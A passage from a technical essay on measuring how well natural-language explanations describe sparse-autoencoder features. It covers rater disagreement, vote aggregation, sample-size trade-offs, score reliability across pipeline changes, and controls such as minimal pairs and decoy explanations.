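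Palotti and colleagues found something similar with medical web searches. Paid medical students made the official judgments. The researchers also collected judgments from unpaid medical students, as a class exercise, and from volunteers without medical training. The table gives τ between the official ranking of systems and the ranking from each alternative set of judgments.

| Alternative judgments | Precision of the top ten | Mean average precision |
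|---|---|---|
| Another paid student, where two had judged | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Unpaid medical students | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Volunteers without medical training | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Random labels | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The first row overstates how well the paid students did, because only 13 of the 66 queries had two paid judges and the rest kept their original labels. The second row shows that, on mean average precision, the unpaid medical students' judgments reproduced the official ranking hardly better than random labels did.

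But the unpaid students' judgments differed systematically from the paid students'. The queries described symptoms, such as "itchy lumps skin", and the paid students judged whether a page supported the correct diagnosis, while the unpaid students tended to judge whether it matched the words of the query. On the seven topics they shared with one paid assessor, the unpaid students gave pages an average grade of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the assessor gave an average of 0.02. Both groups studied medicine, so the difference more likely came from the unpaid students' lack of training in the task and the time limit in class. Adding more students from the same class would have made their average more precise without bringing it closer to the official judgments.

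Crowdworkers could misread feature explanations in the same way. Given "legal text", they might accept anything that mentions a court, while a lawyer might accept only documents with legal force. *Beyond Top Activations* acknowledges that raters without specialist knowledge may also favour simple explanations over more accurate complex ones. An explanation like "bacterial protein names" could get a low score because the raters don't recognise the names.

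Some influences on raters have nothing to do with the input or the explanation. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, found that labels in large crowdsourcing projects varied with factors including the time of day, the day of the week, fatigue, and anchoring on earlier items. They object to calling this simple error, since it follows well-known patterns in human psychology. The variation is still unwanted in a feature evaluation, and it won't average out if every rater sees the inputs in the same order. Shuffling the order separately for each rater lets at least some of it average out.

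### Three ways to combine votes

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise need a rule for turning several votes into one label. The simplest is a majority vote. With three raters who each err 23% of the time, the majority is wrong on 13% of inputs. If only 50 of 1,000 images show the concept, the majority will correctly accept about 43 of them and wrongly accept about 128 of the others, so three quarters of the accepted images don't show it.

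For example, the legal-text feature is active on 900 of the dataset's 5,000 legal passages, so its activation rate among matching inputs is 0.18. If three such raters judged all 100,000 passages by majority vote, they would accept about 17,100 as legal, and the estimated rate would fall to 0.05. Collecting more judgments of the same quality on other passages wouldn't correct the estimate.

Bayesian aggregation, the Bayes' rule calculation from the crowd study, accounts for prevalence by starting from the odds of a match before any votes. With an error rate of 23%, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23 ≈ 3.35 and each "no" divides them by 3.35. At a prevalence of 5%, the prior odds are 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053. Two "yes" votes and one "no" raise them to 0.18, a probability of 15%. Even after three "yes" votes, there is a one-in-three chance that the image doesn't show the concept.

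| "Yes" votes out of three | Majority vote | Average vote | Probability of a match, 5% prior | Probability of a match, 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The last two columns differ a lot, so a single label can depend heavily on a guess about prevalence. This matters less for the correlation. Of the priors the researchers tried, those between 0.02 and 0.2 all worked well, probably because changing the prior mostly rescales the labels, and rescaling doesn't change a correlation. The match rate and the activation rate do depend on scale, so the choice of prior matters more for them.

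Both methods treat all raters as equally reliable. Dawid and Skene proposed a way around this in 1979, which estimates each rater's reliability without knowing the correct answers:

1. Label every input by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater with these labels to estimate how often that rater wrongly says "yes" and how often they wrongly say "no".
3. Recalculate the probability that each input matches, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors.
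4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A "yes" from a rater who errs 5% of the time multiplies the odds of a match by 19. Two raters who each err 23% of the time and both say "no" divide the odds by only 11, so the careful rater outweighs them. The method needs many judgments from each rater, including enough on matching inputs to estimate how often that rater misses a match. A rater who judges a single batch of 15 images for a rare concept may never see a match.

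The larger problem is that Dawid and Skene's method treats a minority reading as error. Suppose three of five raters count news reports on trials as legal text and two consistently don't. The method will estimate that the two often miss legal text and will give their "no" votes less weight, even on passages where they are right. It can't represent the possibility that both groups are applying the explanation sensibly.

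*Beyond Top Activations* reports that Bayesian aggregation cuts the number of ratings per image about threefold. In the simulation with 23% error, aggregation helped more when the researchers also chose the images well. With uniform sampling, Bayesian aggregation still required 25 times as many judgments as the full method, and majority voting required 40 times as many. The reductions also depend partly on the SigLIP prior, which carries a risk of circularity.

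### Whether some inputs are harder than others

The crowd's votes are evidence against a single error rate for every image, which is the purest form of the view that disagreement is noise. If each rater independently erred on 23% of images, and was as likely to accept a wrong image as to reject a right one, κ could not exceed 0.29, however common right images were. In the validation test κ was 0.40, so either the errors mostly went in one direction or raters tended to make them on the same images.

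The researchers tested the second possibility by giving each combination of image and concept its own error rate. They assumed these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and chose the curve that best fitted the crowd's votes. Its mean is again 23%, but the rates vary widely. About a third of images would have an error rate below 10%, and about one in eight would have one above 50%. For that last group, most raters disagree with the ImageNet label, so adding raters makes the majority vote more likely to contradict it.

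This model described the votes better than the simple one but recovered the correlations slightly less accurately. The researchers aren't sure why, and suggest that even nine ratings per image may be too few to estimate a separate error rate for each image. Their result supports using the simple formula to estimate correlations, but it doesn't show that all images are equally hard. Some of the images that most raters got "wrong" may also have had an incorrect or debatable ImageNet label.

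### The case for keeping disagreement

In natural language processing, the view that many disagreements are legitimate is called human label variation. Its supporters prefer to keep the distribution of answers rather than reduce it to a single label. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (Urbano, Marrero and colleagues, 2012) illustrates why with a search evaluation project in which pairs of students judged about 100 web pages for each of 16 topics. The average κ was 0.42 (including one topic judged by two members of staff), but it ranged from 0.10 to 0.74 across topics.

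Carelessness probably doesn't explain this range. The organisers included pages from unrelated topics as a check, and in 326 judgments of these pages, students accepted a page only once. On some topics, one student seems to have been stricter than the other. For example, on a topic with a κ of 0.22, one student accepted nine times as many pages as the other, including every page the other accepted. A formula that treats such differences as random errors would misrepresent both students' judgments.

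Items planted to catch careless raters can also mislead. *Overview of EIREX 2011* (Urbano, Martín and colleagues, 2012) reports that students accepted 41 of 266 pages planted as non-relevant. When the researchers inspected those 41 pages, they mostly agreed with the students. If researchers plant random passages as sure non-matches for "formal writing", the most careful raters might fail the check, because some of the passages could be formal.

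Parry and colleagues asked their annotators to write down how they had understood each query, which revealed different readings. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined someone who wanted to know how a sibling's speech would be affected. The other imagined a medical reader who already knew the definitions and needed the specific types, so this annotator rejected nearly everything. The three sets of judgments for this query had a κ of 0.06. For "do goldfish grow", annotators disagreed about passages that referred to the goldfish only as "it". Some accepted such a passage because the context suggested it was probably about goldfish, while others required the passage to make sense by itself. Raters face the same choice when they see 32 tokens from the middle of a lease.

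The new annotators also agreed with each other more than with the original assessor. On yes/no judgments, κ was 0.34 to 0.47 between two new annotators and 0.28 to 0.31 between a new annotator and the original assessor. If all the raters were judging against the same correct answers and making independent errors at the same rate, we would expect every pair to agree about equally. Part of the gap may come from the sample, which the researchers selected using the original grades.

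Forcing raters to choose a single answer can also distort the choice of a machine judge, because a judge can lose points for an answer that the human rater would also have considered acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studies items that have more than one correct rating. The judge selected by the usual comparison with human ratings performed 34% worse than the judge selected after allowing for several correct answers. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that allowing several answers might improve its own validation test. The simplest way to do this for features would be to let raters answer "yes", "no" or "either is reasonable".

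Raters' disagreements about features can be checked against the activations, an independent measurement that search results lack. If a feature is moderately active on passages that split the raters and strongly active on those that everyone accepts, the share of "yes" votes carries information about the feature. Averaging the votes preserves that information, while Bayesian aggregation would mostly remove it, since with a 5% prior a two-to-one vote becomes a label of 0.15. If the feature's activations are similar on disputed passages and clear non-matches, little is lost by removing the disagreement. Nobody seems to have run this comparison, although the votes and activations from the crowd study would be enough.

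Having the same people judge some inputs again a few days later is also an easy way to tell noise from different readings of the explanation. Raters who made a mistake will often change their answers, while those who understand the explanation differently will mostly repeat them. Not every input needs to be judged again. In its experiments on search, *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* modelled disagreement almost as reliably from about 40 double-judged documents per topic as from judging everything twice.

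### Writing down the scope before judging

TREC usually reduces differences in interpretation by having the person who creates a topic write a narrative defining what counts as relevant. Parry and colleagues report that titles in the TREC-6 collection averaged under three words and narratives 65. Feature explanations usually have only the equivalent of a title. A definition doesn't have to be long to be useful. In 2011, Urbano and colleagues replaced their generic definition of relevance with one written for each topic. For "Use of gold units in CrowdFlower", a page got a 2 if it explained what gold units were and gave tips on using them for quality control, a 1 if it only explained what they were, and a 0 if it only mentioned them.

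A scope note for "legal text" might have three rules:

- Accept leases, statutes, rulings and other text that has legal force or argues about what the law requires.
- Reject text that only mentions a court, a lawyer or a crime, such as a news report on a trial.
- Judge only the words shown, so a sentence that could come from any business letter doesn't match, even if it comes from a contract.

The evidence that such notes increase agreement is weak. TREC-6 topics had narratives, but *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* reports an overlap of only 0.33 between the official assessors and a team from the University of Waterloo. The queries that Parry and colleagues used had no narratives, yet overlap on yes/no judgments was 0.45 to 0.48. The two teams chose documents in different ways, so the comparison is rough. Parry and colleagues also fixed two narratives for each of three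 queries and split the annotators between them. The query that had caused the most disagreement before still did, and they concluded that ambiguous wording in the query mattered more than which narrative people used. Three queries are too few to settle this, and the experiment compared hard queries with easy ones, not the same query with and without a narrative. The 2011 student project provides no evidence on this, because only one person judged each topic. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* also cites a finding that more detailed instructions didn't reduce assessors' errors.

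But a scope note is worth writing even if κ doesn't rise, because it turns a vague explanation into a definite claim. When a rater accepts a news report, a researcher can fairly call that vote an error only if the note excludes news reports.

The person who wrote a TREC topic can settle borderline cases because the topic describes what that person wanted. A feature explanation usually comes from a language model that saw a few examples, and nobody has the authority to say what it meant. A researcher could therefore abuse the note by seeing which passages activate the feature and fitting the note to exactly those passages. To prevent this, researchers should write the note before the judging and test any different scope as a new explanation, on new inputs. The score applies to the explanation and note together, and someone who reads only "legal text" on a website can't know that the note excludes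 news reports.

Raters will still disagree about some inputs whatever the note contains, and these inputs should count against the explanation because it doesn't determine whether they match. Suppose careful raters agree that 820 of the 1,000 active passages are legal text and 60 are not, but split on the other 120. Among the inactive passages, they agree that 3,500 are legal text and split on 2,000.

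| Disputed passages | Match rate among active inputs | Activation rate among matching inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved in favour of the explanation | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Resolved against it | 0.82 | 0.13 |

The first row counts disputed passages as matches only if they activate the feature, and the second counts them only if they don't. The difference between the rows shows how much the score depends on borderline cases, and a better explanation would reduce it. The second row is safer to quote.

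This penalty makes sense only for disagreements that remain when the inputs are judged again carefully. Three raters who each err at random 23% of the time will split on 53% of inputs even when the explanation is perfectly clear, so counting every split as ambiguity would heavily penalize any explanation. For a large crowd study, a practical compromise is to use the crowd's votes for the overall estimate and have a few careful raters rejudge a random sample of the inputs on which the crowd split. The share that stays disputed estimates how much of the disagreement comes from the explanation.

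## Whether results hold for single features or only for averages

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel when scores are averaged. This helps TREC compare search systems by their average scores over many topics, and it helps in the same way when explanation methods are compared by their average scores over many features. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether one particular feature responds to legal text, because they have only that feature's score to rely on.

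Relevance judgments can be precise enough to show which of two explanation methods is better on average but too noisy to show which explanation is better for a single feature. Suppose method A's explanations truly score 0.05 higher than method B's on every feature, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.10. Over 400 features, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.007, so A's lead is clear. On any one feature, the difference has a standard error of 0.14, so B's explanation will appear better about 36% of the time.

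### How many topics search evaluation needs

IR researchers have argued since the 1970s about how many topics a fair comparison needs, and Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson (2009) review the advice in *A few good topics*. In 1976, Sparck Jones and van Rijsbergen wrote that fewer than 75 topics were of little use, 250 were usually acceptable and 1,000 were sometimes necessary. In 2000, Buckley and Voorhees supported a much lower rule of thumb in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*: at least 25 topics, and preferably 50. Webber and colleagues raised the figure to 150 in 2008. The *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) gives 40 as the generally accepted minimum.

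The numbers differ partly because smaller differences between systems take more topics to detect. Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, estimated how often a second set of topics of the same size would reverse the conclusion from the first. The error rates were higher than they had expected. With 50 topics, two systems had to differ by 0.05 to 0.06 in mean average precision for 95% confidence that they would rank in the same order on another 50.

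Some sets of topics are also more informative than others. Guiver and colleagues tested how well the scores of 96 TREC-8 runs on some of the 50 topics correlated with their scores on all 50. Random sets of 22 topics reached a correlation of 0.95 on average. The best set reached it with 6 topics, while the worst needed 41. These figures somewhat overstate how useful small sets are, because each small set is part of the full set it is used to predict, and nobody can identify the best six topics before judging all 50.

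Features probably vary in how easy they are to explain at least as much as topics vary in how easy they are to search. Nobody has established an equivalent of the 50-topic rule for features, so researchers have to calculate how many features they need from the variation in their own scores.

### More features or more judgments per feature

Suppose a researcher scores F randomly chosen features with n judgments each. If the errors for different features are independent, the average score has a variance of

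σ²/F + v/(F·n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores across features, and v/n is the squared standard error of one feature's score. The first term arises because another random set of features would have a different average even if every score were exact. The second comes from having only n judgments for each feature.

The crowd study of image neurons, which gives realistic numbers for an example, used 180 images for each of 100 neurons. That makes 18,000 judgments per method and network, if the combined votes on one image count as one judgment. The errors that the researchers expected suggest a standard error of about 0.05 per feature, so v = 180 × 0.05² = 0.45. Suppose also that the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. The 18,000 judgments could be divided as follows.

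| Features | Judgments per feature | Standard error for one feature | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 720 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 180 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| 400 | 45 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 1,800 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.006 |

Going from 100 features to 400 cuts the error of the average from 0.016 to 0.009 but doubles the error for each feature. The second term of the formula depends only on F·n, the total number of judgments, which is the same in every row, so it always contributes 0.005. The first term shrinks as the number of features grows.

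In practice, each additional feature takes extra work, because someone has to record its activations and produce an explanation. If that takes as much work as c judgments, the average is most precise for a given amount of work with √(c·v/σ²) judgments per feature. Here v/σ² is 20, so if c is also 20, the best number is 20 judgments per feature.

The formula also stops working when n is very small. Ten inputs may not include a single match, and the correlation is then undefined. Averaging removes only errors that differ from feature to feature. If top-and-random sampling inflates every feature's score, an average over 1,800 features will have little random error but will still be too high.

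For a claim about one feature, the trade-off favors more judgments per feature. With 45 judgments, a measured score of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.70. Features selected for their high scores also tend to be overestimated, because some of them scored high by luck. If scores and errors are roughly normally distributed, a feature's expected true distance from the average is its measured distance multiplied by σ²/(σ² + v/n). This factor is 0.90 with 180 judgments and 0.69 with 45, so a feature that scores 0.30 above average on 45 judgments is probably only about 0.21 above it.

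A sensible compromise is to judge many features on a few inputs each, pick the interesting ones, and judge those again on several hundred new inputs. The second score should be used alone, because combining it with the first would bring back some of the luck that affected which features were picked.

### What happens when the pipeline changes

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much the autointerpretability score of a feature changes when researchers repeat the evaluation slightly differently. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 active features per experiment, and four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They varied one choice at a time:

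- The corpus was the Pile (the mixed collection of text on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
- For each of five draws, they picked 10 texts at random from the 100 that activated the feature most, and produced a new explanation and score.
- The explainer, the model that writes the explanation, was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- For the wording, they compared each explanation with three paraphrases of it.

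They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a feature's score changes between repetitions. An ICC of 1 means every feature gets the same score each time. An ICC of 0 means two scores for the same feature are no more alike than scores for two different features. The ICC is the same ratio as the factor of 0.90 or 0.69 in the example with 18,000 judgments. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.50 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. Each cell shows Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

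| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The first row is the most worrying, because the choice of examples is arbitrary. A low ICC across corpora is less worrying, since a feature may behave differently in computer code and in an encyclopedia. But the scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

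The instability persists even when the explanation barely changes. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced the explanation "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" or something very close to it. Its simulation score still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the texts used for scoring, and that checking whether explanations agree can't replace repeating the scoring.

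### Reading the low correlations

Some of this instability affects all features at once. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. If the random choices were independent for each feature, the average over more than 200 features would move by only about 0.02. On Apertus, the five averages were similar and in the same order. Something about each draw seems to have raised or lowered nearly every score, perhaps because it took texts from the same positions in every feature's ranking, though that is a guess. The ICC counts such a shift as noise, even though it wouldn't change which features score highest. Because the averages also shift, the paper's summary that average scores look stable and only single-feature scores don't isn't right for simulation.

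Detection has a different weakness. The researchers scored each feature on 10 active and 10 inactive texts with yes/no answers, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. The standard deviation across features within a draw was only 0.05 to 0.06, so a single answer can move a feature's score by about as much as features typically differ. A low ICC is therefore unsurprising, and more texts per feature would probably raise it.

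A shift that affects every score equally doesn't change which features rank highest, so the overlap between lists of top features is a useful second check. Van der Ben and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring features in each draw, divided the number that two lists shared by the number that appeared in either, and compared the result with what random lists would give. The overlap was 0.8 times the chance level on Pythia and 1.0 times on Apertus for simulation, 2.1 and 1.0 times for detection, and 1.7 and 2.2 times for purity. Chance overlap is so small that even at double that level, two Pythia draws shared fewer than one of their top ten features on average. Fuzzing had the highest overlap, at about two features in ten.

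A good ICC doesn't guarantee a stable top ten either. When the explainer changed, detection had an ICC of 0.75 on Pythia, but the overlap implies that the two top-ten lists shared only one feature. Detection scores move in steps of 0.05, so many features must have tied, and which of them made the list may depend on how the program breaks ties. With reworded explanations, nine of the ten features stayed the same.

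### How much of the variance comes from the SAE

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared these effects with the effect of SAE architecture, using standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. They used a variance decomposition to divide the variance in scores among the five factors they had varied. Architecture accounted for at most 2% of the variance on Pythia and at most 3% on Apertus, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15%. The draw of examples accounted for about half of the variance in simulation and over 60% in purity, and the corpus accounted for 60% of the variance in detection on Pythia.

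These shares depend on how far the researchers varied each factor. Adding a more unusual corpus would shrink the share for architecture, and adding a very bad SAE would increase it. Researchers can still compare architectures when that share is small. Guiver and colleagues cite an analysis of search results by Banks and others in which the topic affected scores more than the system did. TREC can still rank systems because it tests them all on the same topics. Similarly, researchers can compare two SAEs by using the same corpus, explainer and judge for both, as long as those choices affect both SAEs' scores about equally.

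Comparisons between two papers that made different choices lack this protection. If one paper reports a simulation score of 0.5 and the other reports 0.3, the gap could easily come from which examples were drawn. Van der Ben and colleagues warn mainly against this kind of comparison, and their evidence supports the warning.

All of their scores came from one machine judge, Gemini Flash, so the ICCs can't be carried over to human raters. Small samples would be a problem for people too, since ten texts are few for any judge, but people might be more or less sensitive to wording. To test reliability with human raters, one could draw two independent samples of 180 inputs for each of 50 features, have different raters judge the two samples, and compute the ICC of the resulting scores. This would also take 18,000 judgments. An ICC of 0.90 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.83 to 0.94.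 A first check that needs no new judgments is to split the existing ones for each feature into random halves and see how well the two scores agree.

### Repeatable averages in SAEBench

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, a standard set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One test averages an autointerpretability score over 1,000 random features. Five runs with different random seeds on an SAE for Gemma 2 2B gave an average of 0.839 and a standard deviation of only 0.004.

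The average can vary little between runs even when scores for single features are very noisy, because averaging over 1,000 features reduces independent errors by a factor of about 32. When Chanin used the same 1,000 features in every run, the standard deviation fell to 0.002. By the variance formula, these results imply a spread of about 0.11 between features' true scores and an error of about 0.06 in each feature's score. These estimates are close to the 0.15 and 0.05 assumed for the 18,000 judgments, but they are rough because they rely on standard deviations from five runs. On a smaller SAE for the same model, using the same features in every run made no difference to the standard deviation.

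When two SAEs have each been scored once, Chanin counts them as different if their scores differ by more than 3.93 standard deviations. This number is the product of √2, which accounts for noise in both scores, and 2.78, the 95% cutoff when the standard deviation is estimated from five runs. For the autointerpretability score, the threshold is 0.016, so a lead of 0.01 could be chance.

A lead of 0.02 would pass, but it would show only that one trained SAE scores higher than another, and training both designs again might reverse the order. Chanin examined this with four closely related variants of the Matryoshka SAE, a design that trains nested sets of features of increasing size. He trained each variant three times and scored it at nine points during training. The variant accounted for 16% of the variance in autointerpretability scores, the training run for 11%, and the point in training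 for 72%. Part of that 72% is real improvement during training. In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 10% in about 2% of cases and 20% in less than 0.1%, so 16% is weak evidence that the variants differ at all.

Only 7 of the 34 scores in the audit had a variance share above 20%. For nine others, each of the three training runs had a different winner. Chanin notes that picking winners at random would produce three different ones about 38% of the time, so this result adds little to the evidence from the variance shares.

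Whether different scores rank SAEs the same way depends mostly on how much the SAEs differ. The rankings from different scores had an average correlation of 0.08 among the four similar SAEs and 0.44 in a second group of four SAEs with deliberately large differences. Most published improvements to SAEs are closer in size to the differences among the similar SAEs. Judging more features wouldn't make those rankings more reliable, because the extra features would all come from the same few training runs. Researchers who want to claim that one design is better need several trained SAEs of each design.

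### Testing a difference between methods

The best way to compare two explanation methods is to have both explain the same features and run a paired test. For each feature, the researcher subtracts one method's score from the other's, then tests whether the average difference is large relative to its standard error. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some features being easier to explain than others.

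With 100 features and 180 judgments each, the average for each method has a standard error of 0.016. The difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.022 if the methods explain different features, and 0.014 if they explain the same features and their scores correlate at 0.6. Comparing the methods on different features would take 2.5 times as many features to reach a standard error of 0.014.

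Comparisons of SAE architectures can't normally use matched pairs of features, because a feature in one SAE has no exact counterpart in another. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The largest difference on Pythia was on simulation, where the standard SAE beat Matryoshka by 0.44, but the two differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing. A study needs about 390 features per architecture to detect a d of 0.2 four times out of five. Theirs had at most 267 per condition, so it could have missed small differences.

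Treating every judgment as independent can also make confidence intervals too narrow. In the example with 100 features, pooling all 18,000 judgments gives a standard error of 0.005, less than a third of the 0.016 that applies to features in general. The smaller figure is correct only for a claim about those particular 100 features. For a broader claim, the features are the sample, so a researcher can compute the interval by repeatedly drawing 100 features with replacement from the 100 in the study, recalculating the average each time, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of those averages.

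Comparing several methods raises the risk of a false positive. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (Otero, Parapar and Ferro, 2023) gives the example of four systems, which form six pairs ("qrels" is information retrieval shorthand for relevance judgments). If no real differences exist, six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. Five explanation methods form ten pairs, and ten such tests have a 40% chance.

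The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs, but it misses many real differences when there are many pairs. Otero and colleagues instead use a randomised version of Tukey's test. It shuffles the systems' scores within each topic many times and records the gap between the highest and lowest average after each shuffle. Two systems differ significantly if the gap between their averages is larger than 95% of the recorded gaps. To compare explanation methods, one would shuffle their scores within each feature.

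Significance also matters when researchers test a method that collects fewer judgments. They usually check whether the smaller set ranks systems in the same order as the full set. Otero and colleagues point out that three systems could keep the same order while every significant difference between them disappears. Kendall's τ would be 1, but anyone using the smaller set would conclude that the systems might be equally good. In their experiments, the methods that best preserved the ranking did not always best preserve the significant differences. A new sampling plan for features should be checked for whether it preserves both the ranking and the significant differences.

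### What to report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for papers that use autointerpretability scores.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and type of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Name and version of the model |
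| Stability | ICC, overlap of the top features, or both |

The list leaves out the machine judge, although earlier work that the paper cites found that the choice of judge affects scores. A study with human raters should report who the raters were, what instructions they received and how many of them judged each input. If the sampling was weighted, readers also need the selection probabilities. A comparison of SAE designs should give the number of separately trained SAEs.

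For the stability item, van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with several random draws and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap of top features is less than twice the chance level. The ICC threshold is lenient for claims about single features, because at an ICC of 0.5 the error in a feature's score is as large as the true spread between features. If that spread is 0.15, the 95% confidence interval for one feature extends 0.29 in each direction, so a score of 0.50 could belong to an excellent explanation or a poor one. Claims about a particular feature should therefore include that feature's own confidence interval.

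## Whether a correct description shows that the component encodes the property

Raters who check the description "legal text" against a feature judge only whether certain passages are legal text. Even if enough careful judgments show that the description fits the feature well, they don't show that the feature represents legal content or that the model uses it to write about the law. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, makes a similar distinction for sentiment. A feature may predict the sentiment of a text, help researchers steer the sentiment of the output, or play a part in the model's own decision about sentiment, and each of these claims needs a different test.

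| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Legal text" predicts when the feature activates | Judgments on a representative sample of inputs |
| The feature tracks legal content and not something that usually accompanies it | Activations on inputs that have one property without the other |
| The model uses the feature to handle legal text | Changes in the output when researchers alter the feature |

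Judgments of inputs directly test only the claim about prediction. They can help test the other two claims only when combined with specially chosen inputs or an experiment on the model.

### Legal text or formal writing

A probing dataset might contain 500 leases and statutes, all of them formal, and 9,500 everyday chat messages, none of them legal or formal. If a feature is active on 450 of the legal passages and 50 of the messages, "legal text" and "formal register" both have a match rate among active inputs of 0.90 and an activation rate among matching inputs of 0.90. The two explanations fit exactly the same passages, so no scoring formula can separate them, and neither can more raters or more judgments.

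Now suppose we add 200 informal legal passages, such as messages between tenants about what their lease allows, and 200 formal passages unrelated to law, such as scientific abstracts. The feature is active on 10 of the informal legal passages and 170 of the formal nonlegal ones.

| | Original dataset, either explanation | Expanded dataset, "legal text" | Expanded dataset, "formal register" |
|---|---|---|---|
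| Match rate among active inputs | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Activation rate among matching inputs | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

The raters correctly accepted the leases as legal text, and they would give the same answers again. But the researcher was wrong to infer from those answers that the feature responds to legal content.

A large natural dataset usually contains some informal legal text and some formal non-legal text, but there may be too little of either to tell the two descriptions apart. If there were only five passages of each kind, and the feature were active on all five formal ones and none of the informal ones, both rates would be 0.89 for "legal text" and 0.90 for "formal register". A few hundred judgments would be too few to detect that difference. The researcher has to look for the unusual passages or write them.

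### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one property and are otherwise as similar as possible. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020) used them to train classifiers for traits of Indian English. The researchers wrote an example with the trait, such as "chair is black", and edited the trait out to get "the chair is black". The edited sentence is a more informative negative example than a random sentence because it contains a place where the trait could have occurred.

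Linguists have already built large sets of such pairs. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) ran SAEs for five language models on BLiMP, a collection of pairs in which one sentence follows a grammatical rule and the other breaks it. The sentences in each pair are otherwise nearly the same, so a difference in activation is hard to attribute to topic or length.

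The legal feature needs pairs that vary legal content and formality separately.

| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | "The tenant shall pay the rent on the first day of each month." | "You've got to pay your rent on the 1st, it's in the lease." |
| Not legal | "The committee wishes to thank all members for their generous contributions." | "Thanks so much for chipping in, everyone!" |

If the feature tracks formality, it will be more active in the left column than in the right in each row. Raters would have to judge whether each edit changed the intended property and left the other unchanged, ideally without seeing the activations. This is harder than deciding whether a passage is legal text, and the edits will never be perfect. For example, the informal rent sentence also loses the word "shall", so a feature for that word alone would produce the same difference between the two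 rent sentences.

The claim determines what an edit has to preserve. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that a feature for a grammatical contrast should still respond to that contrast when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not keep responding when that word is removed.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tested a supposed reasoning feature in two ways. The researchers reworded reasoning texts to suppress the feature, and they had a language model write texts without reasoning that were meant to activate it. Raters checking this experiment would have to confirm that the reworded texts still contain the original reasoning and that the new texts contain no reasoning.

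### Decoy explanations

Another control is to score an explanation that the researcher has reason to think is wrong. If this decoy scores as well as the real explanation, the test can't support the real one.

The easiest decoy is an explanation written for another component. Huang and colleagues used this kind of decoy in their 2023 audit of GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The real explanations were inaccurate, with an average F₁ of 0.56, but they were far from arbitrary, since randomly paired explanations had an F₁ of zero.

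The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers used groups of neurons. For each explanation, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations of 16 neurons whether a string fitted the explanation. F₁ was 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose explanations were most similar to it, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from one layer. A high score for a classifier trained on many components is therefore weak evidence that those particular components represent the property.

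Borrowed explanations usually make weak decoys, since "legal text" would easily outscore "fantasy games". A better decoy is a property that tends to occur together with the one in the explanation. *Probing the Probes* (2025) built decoys of this kind for concept probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a concept from a network's activations. It compared each ordinary probe with one deliberately trained to detect properties that merely accompany the concept, and found that ordinary probes often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on such properties.

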